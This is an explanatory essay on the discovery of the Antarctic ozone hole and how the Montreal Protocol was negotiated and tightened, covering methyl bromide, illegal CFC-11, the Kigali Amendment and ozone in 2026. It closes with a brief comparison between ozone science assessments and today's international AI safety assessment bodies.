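Scientists had expected CFCs to thin the ozone layer by only about 1 per cent a decade, averaged over the whole world. At that rate a 40 per cent loss would take some 400 years. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that researchers were also watching a different part of the sky. They thought the damage would appear first at a height of about 40 kilometres, where ozone varies little naturally. They did not expect to detect a change in the total for a decade or more, because it varies a good deal and instruments drift. (Both authors worked on NASA's ozone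 satellites.)

The British team thought the forecasters had also modelled the wrong place. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) pointed out that recent assessments had used one-dimensional models of the air at 30° north, and that people often treated the results as global estimates. Air at that latitude, roughly Cairo's, never goes through months of darkness and extreme cold. The models also lacked the reactions on cloud particles that release so much chlorine over Antarctica.

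Past measurements gave little warning either. Benedick says that chlorine over Antarctica rose from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to more than 2 before it had a visible effect on ozone there. Anyone who extended the ozone trend from earlier decades would have predicted no visible change.

Farman and his colleagues had found no change in the circulation of the lower stratosphere, so they looked for a chemical cause and suggested that the cold made Antarctic air unusually sensitive to rising chlorine. When they plotted the two trends together, the fall in ozone closely matched the rise in CFCs, but two quantities can change together for unrelated reasons. They also had the chemistry partly wrong, because they thought chlorine acted mainly by altering the balance between two nitrogen oxides. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions the following year.

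Two other explanations were still credible at the end of 1985. Air poor in ozone might have been rising from below and pushing ozone-rich air aside, or the loss might have followed the solar cycle. Farman later said people kept telling him the loss was "all transport", meaning winds, even though his group had checked the winds and temperatures over Halley and found no change.

### Why the first readings met with doubt

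The British team itself worried that its instrument at Halley might be faulty, because American satellites had been measuring Antarctic ozone since 1970 and nobody had announced a loss. EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer* reports that Farman decided to publish after even larger losses in 1983 and 1984. By then a second British station, a thousand miles away, had also recorded a spring decline. The Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole* identifies that station as Faraday and dates the decline at both stations to the mid-1970s.

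Shanklin had also written to NASA's centre at Wallops Island in October 1983, reporting ozone values of around 200 units and asking whether satellite data could confirm them. He wondered whether the 1982 eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón might be responsible. Wallops measured ozone from the ground and with balloons and rockets, but the satellite instruments belonged to another NASA centre, Goddard. An official replied that he had passed the letter to a colleague. No record shows that the colleague contacted Goddard. Goddard could not have confirmed the readings yet anyway, because it was running about nine months behind and did not process the October 1983 data until the following June.

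The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had meanwhile found unusually low ozone over Syowa, another Antarctic station, and presented his results at a conference in Greece in 1984. Martin Heimann wrote in a comment on Schmidt's article that people at the conference told Chubachi to go back and check his calibration.

### What the satellite software did

Benedick told the Senate that satellites had missed the collapse because their computers rejected any reading far below what the models predicted. The story is popular, and *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, teaching material from the Lawrence Hall of Science, repeats it and invites students to suggest advice for NASA.

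Friedrich Pukelsheim, a German statistician, tried to trace the story. He could not remember where he had first heard it, and colleagues he asked at conferences had no facts to offer. Then, in 1987, he read it in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. The newspaper had thrown its material away, but its journalist sent him to the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who also knew the story and suggested that he ask NASA. Richard McPeters, who by then led NASA's ozone processing team, replied, and Pukelsheim published the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990). McPeters called the story a myth and blamed a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing and had answered a question wrongly on the television programme *NOVA*.

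According to McPeters, the software marked suspect readings but never deleted them. The instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and some were bound to be bad, so the software flagged any ozone reading below 180 units. That threshold was reasonable because nobody had reliably measured ozone that low. In July 1984, staff working through the data for the previous October noticed a sudden jump in flags.

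The NASA team suspected that the satellite instrument was faulty and looked for a ground reading to check it against. Halley did not send its data to the international archive that NASA used, but the South Pole station did. That station had reported 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180, but its observers had used the wrong wavelengths, so the reading was invalid. In October 1984, new data from the Pole agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August.

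McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team, and Farman was more critical. In an oral-history interview quoted in a reader's comment on Schmidt's article, he said that the software had flagged about 70 per cent of the October readings and nobody was looking. He thought NASA had found out in about January 1985, but the abstract Schmidt published shows that it knew at least a month earlier. The only evidence that staff noticed the problem as early as the summer of 1984 is their own account.

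Benedick was therefore half right. The software did keep the lowest readings out of the ordinary results, but it did not hide them from the scientists, who spent several months deciding whether to believe them. (He also blamed Japanese satellites, but the Japanese readings that Bhartia and McPeters describe came from balloons at Syowa.)

This correction affects estimates of how much the British paper contributed to the treaty. UKRI cites a 2015 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the Montreal Protocol would have come five to ten years later if Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin had not made their discovery when they did. But the NASA team was already scheduled to present in Prague three months after the British paper appeared. Schmidt thinks that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would have reported the hole soon enough, with much the same effect on the negotiations. Scientists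 ignored Chubachi's conference talk, but a satellite map showing ozone loss over a whole continent would have been harder to ignore. Deloitte's figure is more believable as an estimate of the delay if nobody had measured Antarctic ozone at all.

### A picture of a hole

UKRI describes the British paper as a considerable shock to the world. Farman remembered a quieter reception. It seemed to him that nobody who knew anything about ozone had read the paper. Then he got a call from the American embassy in London, asking if he would like to see some satellite maps that Robert Watson was bringing over.

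Bhartia had shown the first of these maps in Prague in August 1985. It confirmed the British finding and showed that the loss covered the continent. Sherwood Rowland borrowed a copy at a scientific meeting in Salzburg later that month and passed it to the *New York Times*, which published it on 7 November. Schmidt also credits Rowland with the term "hole" and says this article was its first public use. Farman thought the word came from somebody at a NASA press briefing and said no one would admit to it.

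The word "hole" was an exaggeration. More than half of the ozone was still there, and most of the rest came back by summer. But a shield with a hole in it was far easier for most people to picture than a change in Dobson units, and climate change had no image that worked as well. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argues in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* that most people have little reason to learn specialised science, and that the ozone threat was an exception because it matched metaphors they already knew from popular culture. He also calls it a "hot crisis" because it felt close and urgent.

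People who were involved say much the same. Shanklin thought politicians acted quickly because scientists could show them a picture, and because the word "cancer" made ozone a matter of public health. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA at the time, also said the hole was easy to visualise, in *Reagan Administration Officials at First Dismissed the Ozone Hole. Here's What Changed* (Waxman, 2019).

The picture also linked the Antarctic hole to skin cancer in populated countries before the evidence had connected them. The hole was over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives, although it could stretch as far as the tip of South America. EPA's forecasts attributed the extra skin cancers to a gradual thinning of ozone over populated countries. Benedick told the Senate that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss there. The few available measurements of UV-B at ground level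 even showed a decrease. The hole made a forecast of ozone loss much easier to believe, although it gave no direct proof that Americans or Europeans were in danger.

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the ozone hole was "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". In the spring of 1986 environmental groups used it to press for immediate cuts in CFCs. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump." Thomas said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

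### What studies of the press can show

Howland (2006), in *Good press, bad press*, analysed more than 1,000 articles on ozone and climate change from about 25 years of coverage by the Associated Press, United Press International and the *New York Times*. He classified the arguments in each article and the people who made them. He found that the timing and pattern of the arguments about ozone matched the treaty's political success in the United States, while the two sides were still arguing over climate change.

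It is hard to tell from this whether news coverage or political attention came first, because each increases the other. Howland himself says that news coverage both reflects and influences public opinion and policy.

Mazur found that the American media covered ozone depletion prominently from 1987 to 1990, along with climate change, rainforest destruction and species extinction. Before then, the press had mostly ignored all four problems, though experts had known about them for years. Coverage fell after 1990. If that is right, the heaviest attention began about two years after the discovery of the ozone hole and continued for three years after the signing of the treaty. Public interest can hardly have been a reaction to the British paper alone, and some of it was probably a reaction to the treaty.

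An earlier study by Mazur and Lee (1993) also makes the hole look less special. They argue that the global environment became a national concern in the late 1980s largely by accident, because several problems with different supporters became important stories at about the same time, and each made the others seem more newsworthy. The *New York Times*, a few other national news organisations and their sources did much to bring this about. On this account, a good part of the alarm about ozone in 1988 came from stories about other things.

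*National television evening news coverage of ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect*, a University of Tennessee thesis, examined every national evening news report on the two subjects from 1974 to 1989 to test whether a social problem passes through four stages as the public comes to recognise it. The coverage generally fitted this pattern, but it moved back and forth between claims and counterclaims, and scientists, companies, politicians, campaigners and ordinary citizens entered and left it over time.

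All these studies measure news coverage, which is only a rough guide to what people thought. The best evidence would be answers to the same survey question about the ozone layer from, say, early 1985, 1986 and 1988. Without that, a claim that the hole turned the public against CFCs depends on newspapers, the memories of participants and the behaviour of politicians who may have been guessing at public opinion. Ungar's argument has a related weakness, because the two problems he compares differ in more than whether they had a vivid image. Controlling CFCs was also far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels.

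### Who or what moved governments

Benedick says that during the negotiations most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that did not fit the models and might not have been caused by CFCs. He describes the treaty as preventive action against a speculative danger and says that, unlike earlier environmental agreements, it was not a response to a harmful event.

Maxwell and Briscoe say almost the opposite. In their account, scientists had not agreed on the cause of the hole, and political forces set off by the "hole in the sky" drove the talks. If they are right, the treaty was partly a response to an event, and governments showed less foresight than Benedick credits them with.

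The two accounts can be reconciled. Being unable to explain an observation can lead scientists both to leave it out of their forecasts and to be frightened by it. A delegate in 1987 could accept that the hole proved nothing about CFCs and still trust a model less because it had failed to predict the hole.

Haas instead gives most of the credit for the treaty to the network of scientists and officials he calls an epistemic community. Scott Barrett and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein stress national self-interest, particularly that of the United States, which had far more to gain from controls than to lose. The political scientist Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole mattered because it changed how people framed what they already knew. After its discovery, they treated uncertain forecasts as a reason for caution rather than a reason to wait.

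Four facts limit what these explanations can claim:

- Governments meeting in Vienna in March 1985 had already planned to reopen talks on controls, with 1987 as the target. *Nature* did not publish the hole until 16 May 1985.
- The American CFC industry accepted the idea of international limits in September 1986, when scientists still disagreed about the cause of the hole.
- The European Community opposed strong controls when formal talks resumed in December 1986, although Europeans had seen the same hole.
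- Scientists announced the first strong chemical evidence from that year's Antarctic expedition about two weeks after governments had signed.

The Vienna date fits Maxwell and Briscoe's account least well. Özçelik (2021) notes in *Ozone Diplomacy, Ozone Regime Negotiations, and the Arctic* that governments had been negotiating since January 1982. They had set a date for another attempt before the public knew about the hole. A few scientists did know about it. NASA had submitted its abstract and the British paper was on its way to publication, but neither Benedick nor the NASA scientists suggest that the delegates in Vienna had heard about the hole.

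Their account better explains what happened next. It relies on fear, and people can be afraid without proof, so it hardly matters that the proof came after the signing. The hole could also have influenced American companies indirectly. DuPont feared strict rules at home, and a frightening picture in the newspapers made such rules more likely.

European producers would accept only a limit that left room for some growth, even though people in London and Paris could see the same maps of the ozone hole. This suggests that the hole was not enough by itself to win support for stricter controls. It may have been enough in West Germany. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* cites a May 1987 report in *Nature* headlined "West Germany Strives Toward CFC Elimination by 2000", published while Britain was still resisting. The difference probably depended on who could use the public alarm. In the United States,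 campaigners had a court order against EPA and senators had bills ready. West Germany had a Green Party, while the British government was listening to ICI.

Haas can explain the date of the Vienna Convention, since scientists and officials had kept the subject under discussion through the years when the public had lost interest. He can also explain why DuPont acted before anyone understood the hole, because its own scientists had used much the same models as the international assessment and did not like the results. The late proof about Antarctica is also consistent with his account, because the experts already accepted the general theory that chlorine destroys ozone.

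But Haas also has trouble explaining Europe's position, because the Community opposed deep cuts despite having co-sponsored the 1985 assessment. His answer, that the experts worked mainly through the United States and DuPont, is plausible. If it is right, the Europeans gave way at least partly to American pressure, since the science available to them was much the same in December 1986 as in April 1987.

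Self-interest best explains European resistance, since the Community's producers had spare capacity, export markets and spray-can customers to protect. It also explains how a government could sign without waiting for proof. The economists who advised Reagan worked from forecasts of gradual ozone loss, and their figures would have favoured a treaty even if the ozone hole had never been discovered.

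The timing does not fit this explanation. The United States had much the same interest in protecting its citizens from skin cancer in 1981, before the Academy lowered its forecast of ozone loss, yet the Reagan administration let EPA's proposal die. The economists sent their results to the White House only in May 1987, nearly six months after the State Department had authorised its delegation to seek deep cuts. Their calculation may have helped to defend the American position, but it cannot have produced it. Something else must have made officials recognise a long-standing interest.

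Litfin offers an answer to that, and her argument fits all four facts. But the fit is only weak support for it, because almost any order of events is compatible with a change in how people interpret evidence. A fair test would be to look for old facts that people used in a new way after the hole appeared, and there are at least two such facts.

In 1986 the EPA pointed out that only an 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up, which officials could have worked out years earlier. DuPont had used scientific uncertainty in the 1970s to argue for delay, but in 1986 it used that uncertainty to argue for a limit.

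These examples support Litfin, but they do not show that the hole was responsible. CFC production had begun to grow again, so a calculation about accumulating chlorine was more relevant than it had been during the recession. DuPont also had commercial and legal reasons to favor caution in 1986.

### Starting the talks, setting the cut and speeding the phase-out

Some of the disagreement over whether the hole "caused" the treaty comes from treating the treaty as a single decision. The hole could have helped start the negotiations, determine the size of the first cut, or bring the later cuts forward, and the evidence differs for each.

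The discovery of the ozone hole did not start the negotiations, but it may have kept them on schedule, since governments can easily miss a target date in a UN resolution when nobody is paying attention. Maxwell and Briscoe date the end of the stalemate to the period after the discovery, and there was certainly more activity in the spring of 1986 than in the spring of 1984. But the 1986 workshops followed from decisions made in Vienna.

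The hole's effect on the size of the cut is the hardest to judge. Between March 1985 and the end of November 1986 the American position moved from a ban on most CFC spray cans to a cut of up to 95 per cent in all uses. News of the hole came in those twenty months, but so did the international assessment, better figures on the growth of CFC use, and the American industry's change of position. EPA was also under legal pressure. All of these pushed the Americans towards a deeper cut, and nobody can say with much confidence what they would have asked for if one had been missing.

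The ozone hole played no direct part in the technical work. The models that scientists compared at Würzburg in April 1987 did not include the chemistry that caused it, so delegates could not use them to calculate how much a 20 or 50 per cent cut would shrink it. If the hole affected the final figure, it did so through politics, above all in Washington. When the Senate voted by 80 to 2 in June 1987 for a cut of at least 50 per cent, senators had had a year and a half to see the picture of the hole. But they had also just read about Hodel's reported suggestion that people use sunglasses for protection, so the vote does not clearly show the hole's influence.

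Bhartia and McPeters write that the hole "arguably" did not directly influence the signing of the protocol. They work for the organisation that produced the well-known maps of the hole and had reason to claim more, so their caution deserves some weight. UKRI states that the discovery "led directly" to the protocol, but it is on the side that made the discovery and has reason to claim credit. The truth is probably somewhere in between. The hole probably raised the Americans' opening demand and made it embarrassing for them to settle for a cut of much less than half. The 50 per cent cut came out of bargaining with Europe and Japan.

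The case that the ozone hole influenced policy is much stronger for the later cuts. Bhartia and McPeters say there is no doubt that the hole helped the public and policymakers to accept a phase-out. Once scientists had tied the hole to chlorine, delegates could no longer set it aside as an anomaly. It was evidence that the models behind the treaty were too optimistic, as Benedick concluded. The treaty also required regular reviews of the science, which gave governments an occasion to act on this evidence.

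The change was clearest in Europe. In March 1989 the *New York Times* reported that the twelve Community countries would ban the chemicals, less than two years after they had resisted even a 50 per cent cut. They already knew about the hole when they resisted the cut, but they had since learned its cause and that ozone was also thinning over the Northern Hemisphere, where their own voters lived.

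## How a 50 per cent cut became a phase-out

Governments signed the treaty in Montreal on 16 September 1987, while a NASA research plane was taking measurements inside the Antarctic ozone hole. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, attributes this account of the timing to Susan Solomon, whose group had proposed the cloud reactions. Governments therefore promised to halve their use of CFCs before they saw the data. Within three years they had agreed to a complete phase-out instead, and two years later they brought its date forward.

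### What the aircraft measured

In August and September 1987, two aircraft flew from Punta Arenas, in the far south of Chile. An ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane, took a single pilot up to about 18 kilometres, where the ozone was disappearing. A converted DC-8 airliner carried scientists at lower altitudes.

James Anderson's group at Harvard had built an instrument for the ER-2 to measure chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone. Loose chlorine atoms are easier to detect, so the instrument drew in air and added nitric oxide:

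ClO + NO → Cl + NO₂

A lamp made the freed chlorine atoms glow, and their brightness showed how much chlorine monoxide the air had contained. A second instrument measured ozone along the same path.

On 16 September the ER-2 flew south across the edge of the polar vortex, the ring of winds that seals off the air over Antarctica in winter. Inside, chlorine monoxide rose to about one part per billion, more than a hundred times the usual amount, and ozone fell by more than half. Even brief rises in chlorine monoxide coincided with dips in ozone.

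The British team had compared rising CFCs with falling ozone over many years, and the two trends could have been a coincidence. The flights made that much less likely. On 23 August, when the sun had barely returned, chlorine monoxide was already high inside the vortex but most of the ozone was still there. Three weeks later the ozone had gone from the air that was rich in chlorine monoxide, as expected if chlorine was destroying it.

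The measurements also counted against the two rival explanations. If air had been rising from below, as one of them proposed, it would have brought extra nitrous oxide, which comes from the ground. Scientists found less of it than usual, which meant the air had been sinking. The other explanation, based on the solar cycle, required high levels of nitrogen oxides, but the levels were very low.

The chemistry also helps to explain why the collapse was so sudden. In the main Antarctic cycle two chlorine monoxide molecules have to meet, so the speed of ozone loss depends on the square of their concentration. Benedick gave the chlorine level over Antarctica as 0.6 parts per billion naturally and more than 2 by the time the damage became visible:

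(2 ÷ 0.6)² ≈ 11

Chlorine had little more than tripled. But if chlorine monoxide rose in proportion, it was destroying ozone about eleven times as fast.

### Losses over populated countries

The flights explained the ozone loss over Antarctica, and the Ozone Trends Panel assessed ozone in the rest of the world. More than 100 scientists spent about 16 months re-examining existing measurements and published their main findings in March 1988.

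Much of the panel's work was correcting errors. A plate on NASA's ozone satellite had darkened in the sunlight, which made ozone seem to fall faster than it had. The panel checked the satellite's readings against ground stations, and then found and corrected mistakes in the stations' records. It also allowed for the solar cycle and other natural changes.

The corrected data showed that ozone between 30° and 64° north had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent from 1969 to 1986. That band includes most of the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. In winter the loss reached about 6 per cent at some latitudes. Earlier studies had partly hidden this winter loss by averaging all the seasons.

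The yearly figures were close to the forecasts. At the expected rate of about 1 per cent a decade, ozone would have fallen by 1.7 per cent over those 17 years. But the winter losses were larger than the models predicted. The panel wrote only that CFCs and other gases might account for all or part of the decline.

Politicians cared less about the panel's careful wording than about where the ozone loss had occurred. During the negotiations, Benedick could not point to any statistically meaningful loss over populated countries, but the panel had now found one. Within days of the panel's report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

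### How the parties tighten the rules

Mostafa Tolba, who had run UNEP during the negotiations, later called Montreal a "start and strengthen" agreement, as Durwood Zaelke and Zerin Osho, two campaigners for stronger controls, recall in The New Indian Express. The strengthening follows a fixed routine:

1. At least every four years, three expert panels report to the treaty's members. One covers the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of ultraviolet light on health and nature, and the third the technology and cost of substitutes.
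2. A government that wants tighter limits sends a proposal to the treaty's secretariat, which circulates it at least six months before the annual meeting.
3. Officials from all the member countries argue over the proposal in a working group, where panel members can answer questions.
4. Governments decide at the annual meeting. They try for consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can pass the proposal, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the industrial ones.
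5. Six months after the official notice goes out, the new limit binds every party, including any that opposed it.

This kind of tightening, called an adjustment, does not need ratification by national parliaments. A government that cannot accept an adjustment may leave the treaty on a year's notice, but it then faces the trade limits on non-members. Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the treaty's list. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

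The science panel still uses Watson's method from the 1985 assessment. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists four co-chairs and hundreds of contributing scientists for the latest edition. The co-chairs come from Britain, the United States and Rwanda.

In their first reports, published in 1989, the panels warned that chlorine would keep rising under the Montreal terms and judged that industrial countries could stop almost all CFC use by 2000. Governments adopted that date in London in June 1990 and replaced it with an earlier one in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table gives the main cuts for industrial countries, measured against consumption in 1986.

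| Meeting | Cuts along the way | End of CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20 per cent from July 1993; 50 per cent from July 1998 | None set |
| London, 1990 | 50 per cent from January 1995; 85 per cent from January 1997 | January 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent from January 1994 | January 1996 |

The first cut agreed in Montreal was not due until July 1993. By then governments had already rewritten the schedule twice.

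A simple sum shows how much the changes were worth. Take the 11 years from January 1995 to December 2005, and count consumption in units of one year at the 1986 level:

Montreal: (3.5 × 0.8) + (7.5 × 0.5) = 6.55

London: (2 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.15) = 1.45

Copenhagen: 1 × 0.25 = 0.25

Under the original terms industrial countries could have used about six and a half years' worth of CFCs in that period, and under the Copenhagen terms three months' worth. (The sum leaves out small exemptions, such as the CFCs in asthma inhalers.)

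The routine was only part of the cause. The Community's environment ministers already supported a ban by March 1989, months before the first panel reports, and DuPont had changed its position a year before that. But the routine gave governments a scheduled meeting, prepared evidence and a quick way to make their decision binding. Earlier, they had taken two and a half years to get from the 1985 Vienna framework treaty to a first set of limits.

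### Why developing countries joined

The trade limits alone did not make joining worthwhile for the country in the earlier example that exported only $5 million worth of refrigerators and faced a $10 million bill for substitutes. Now suppose that somebody else pays $7 million of that bill:

cost of joining: $10 million − $7 million = $3 million

cost of staying out: $5 million

The country does better to join.

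In London, governments set up the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries pay into it, and it covers the agreed extra cost to developing countries of moving away from the controlled chemicals, such as new factory equipment and training for repair technicians. Seven developing and seven industrial countries sit on the committee that approves projects, so the donors cannot run the Fund alone.

Governments gave the Fund $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money mattered, particularly to India, whose diplomat had dismissed ozone loss as a rich man's problem. But the trade limits were starting to apply in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the money and the limits each influenced the two countries.

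The rich countries had a selfish reason to pay, because growth in CFC use elsewhere could have cancelled out their cuts. Developing countries also kept their ten extra years to comply. The International Science Council reports that all 142 developing countries had stopped using CFCs and halons by 2010.

### Targets or problem-solving

In *Fixing the Climate*, Charles Sabel and David Victor explain the treaty's success differently. According to the International Science Council's summary, they argue that governments started from a "thin" consensus about the danger and wrote rather general rules. Chemical companies, their customers and local regulators then had to work out solutions together, and regular reviews showed which attempts had worked. Sabel and Victor call this experimentalist governance.

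Committees under the technology panel did much of this work, one for each main group of uses, such as refrigeration, foams and solvents. Their members included engineers from the companies that used the chemicals. Each committee assessed which uses could switch and when, and which had no alternative yet. Governments could then exempt the uses without alternatives for a limited time and review them later. An engineer who claimed that a product needed CFCs had to convince other engineers, some of whom had already managed without them.

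The electronics firms' quick switch away from CFC-113 fits this account well. No diplomat in 1987 could have written that into a treaty.

It seems wrong to rank the committees above the targets. Companies dropped research on substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and returned to it in earnest only after governments had signed. Engineers could have met to discuss solvents at any time in the early 1980s, but they had little reason to. Sabel and Victor are probably right that the committees made deep cuts practical and showed governments what they could safely demand, but the committees did this under a legal limit that would take effect whether they succeeded or not.

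### When users refused: methyl bromide

Farmers used methyl bromide to kill soil pests before planting crops, especially strawberries. It is highly toxic, and the bromine it releases destroys ozone. Governments added it to the treaty's list of controlled substances in 1992 and later agreed that industrial countries would stop using it by 2005, except for "critical uses" with no workable alternative.

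In E-International Relations, the sociologist Brian Gareau describes what followed. In 2003 the United States warned that its leadership in the treaty was at risk unless its strawberry growers could keep using methyl bromide after the deadline. American officials argued that the alternatives would hurt growers economically, but most of the scientists involved considered them technically and economically feasible. American delegates attacked the experts' findings and relied on private-sector data. Environmental groups objected, with little visible effect.

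The other parties gave way. For 2005, the year use should have ended, they allowed the United States about 37 per cent of the amount it had used in 1991.

The treaty had the same kind of expert committee for methyl bromide as for solvents, but the users had different incentives. Electronics companies expected a ban and preferred to switch at their own pace, while growers competed with farms in countries that had a later deadline. The exemption also undermined joint problem-solving by rewarding growers for not finding an alternative, since a grower who found one would lose the right to use methyl bromide.

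Gareau blames a broader political shift from precaution towards free markets and private-sector science. That may be part of it, but it does not explain why the same governments kept to their CFC limits through those years. The lack of public interest seems at least as important. Voters had heard of the spray can and the ozone hole, but few had heard of methyl bromide, so American officials lost almost no political support by defending it.

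Gareau published his account in 2013, before it was clear how the dispute would end. The exemptions had to be renewed regularly, and governments allowed less each time. By 2016 the American allowance was under 1 per cent of the 1991 level. The phase-out took over a decade longer than planned, and it never covered the methyl bromide that exporters use to fumigate goods before shipping.

### The ozone layer in 2026

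The 2025 ozone hole was one of the smallest in decades, but the 2026 hole was the largest in ten years.

Scientists measure an ozone hole by its area and its mass deficit. The area is the region with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone overhead. The mass deficit is the mass of ozone needed to bring that region back up to 220 units, so it also reflects the hole's depth. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, and ranks the hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. *2025 Ozone Hole Update* (Younger, 2025) gives its largest area as 22.86 million square kilometres.

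The ozone hole reached 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September 2026. By average area it was the seventh largest in 48 years, according to NOAA (2026). It was this large because of the weather. The waves of air that normally rise from below and disturb the polar vortex were unusually weak, so a larger area stayed cold enough for the cloud reactions. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with as much chlorine as in 2000.

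It was also shallower than other large holes. Fakti.bg's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size* (2026), whose headline is wrong, gives a low of 105 Dobson units at the South Pole, compared with 92 in 2006. It adds that chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000. If chlorine monoxide has fallen in proportion, the main reaction should now run at less than half its former speed:

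(2 ÷ 3)² ≈ 0.44

The hole has not shrunk by half, because its area depends largely on how much air gets cold enough for chlorine to destroy ozone, and that air still contains plenty of chlorine.

A single year is therefore weak evidence about recovery, as Suzanne Paulson, an atmospheric chemist in Los Angeles, points out in Kovac's *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*. She adds that the healing has been slower than scientists predicted. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that the 2022 assessment projected a return to 1980 levels by 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. By November 2026 researchers expected Antarctic recovery in the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). These dates assume that countries keep to the rules.

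### Catching illegal CFC-11

Some companies have not kept to the phase-out limits. In 2018, eight years after legal production of CFC-11 had ended almost everywhere, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the chemical was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected.

They could tell because the gas leaves the atmosphere at a known rate. The air then held roughly 5.6 million tonnes of CFC-11. With a lifetime of 52 years, natural processes remove about:

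5.6 million ÷ 52 ≈ 108,000 tonnes a year

If the amount of CFC-11 in the air falls more slowly than the gas breaks down, new emissions must be making up the difference. Old foam and refrigerators leak some CFC-11, but those leaks should shrink with time. Instead, annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced around half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators from a campaign group had found factories using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back.

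No government had reported the illegal production to the treaty's secretariat. Scientists found it through measurements taken outside the country, a method that works only while monitoring continues. WMO now warns that the network for tracking the ozone layer is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### The problem that the substitutes caused

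HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but many warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. HFC use grew fast as more people bought air conditioners. The treaty had helped create this market, and its members already had panels, licensing systems and a fund that dealt with the same companies.

In October 2016, governments meeting in Rwanda adopted the Kigali Amendment to bring HFCs under the treaty. Industrial countries must cut consumption by 85 per cent by 2036, and the last group of developing countries has until 2047. India, for example, freezes its HFC use in 2028 and makes its first cut in 2032. Full compliance could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

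The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a tenth-anniversary briefing, reports that almost all parties met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. That is only one year of decline. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) notes that countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, do not match what scientists measure in the air. The same kind of mismatch exposed the CFC-11 emissions.

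Adding HFCs to the treaty required an amendment, which 22 of the 198 parties had still not ratified by November 2026. Money is a more immediate difficulty. The technology panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Governments meeting in Kigali that November agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to a later allAfrica report. The total is 57 per cent of the panel's lowest estimate and well below the record $965 million for the previous three years, but the developing countries' deadlines did not change.

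## Whether AI has the scientific groundwork that ozone had

AI already has joint international assessments of the kind that ozone negotiators lacked until 1985. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 commissioned a shared review of general-purpose AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

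Two other organisations mainly run tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines new models for dangerous abilities. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

| Body | Who does the work | How often | Where the data come from | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 ozone assessment | About 150 scientists | Once; treaty panels later reported at least every four years | Measurements of air and reaction speeds; companies' production figures | Governments about to negotiate controls |
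| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts | About yearly, with updates | Published research | Governments at AI summits |
| UN panel | 40 experts | Yearly, with shorter briefs | Published research | UN member states |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | As new models appear | Its own tests of models | British government; some results public |
| METR | Non-profit staff | As new models appear | Its own tests of models | Anyone |

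### Authors, data and audience

Both AI reports have the independence that Robert Watson considered essential to the 1985 ozone assessment. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser to Bengio's report, but the authors had full discretion over the text. The members of the United Nations panel serve in a personal capacity. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, so officials in Washington or Beijing cannot easily dismiss the findings as foreign. (Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence.)

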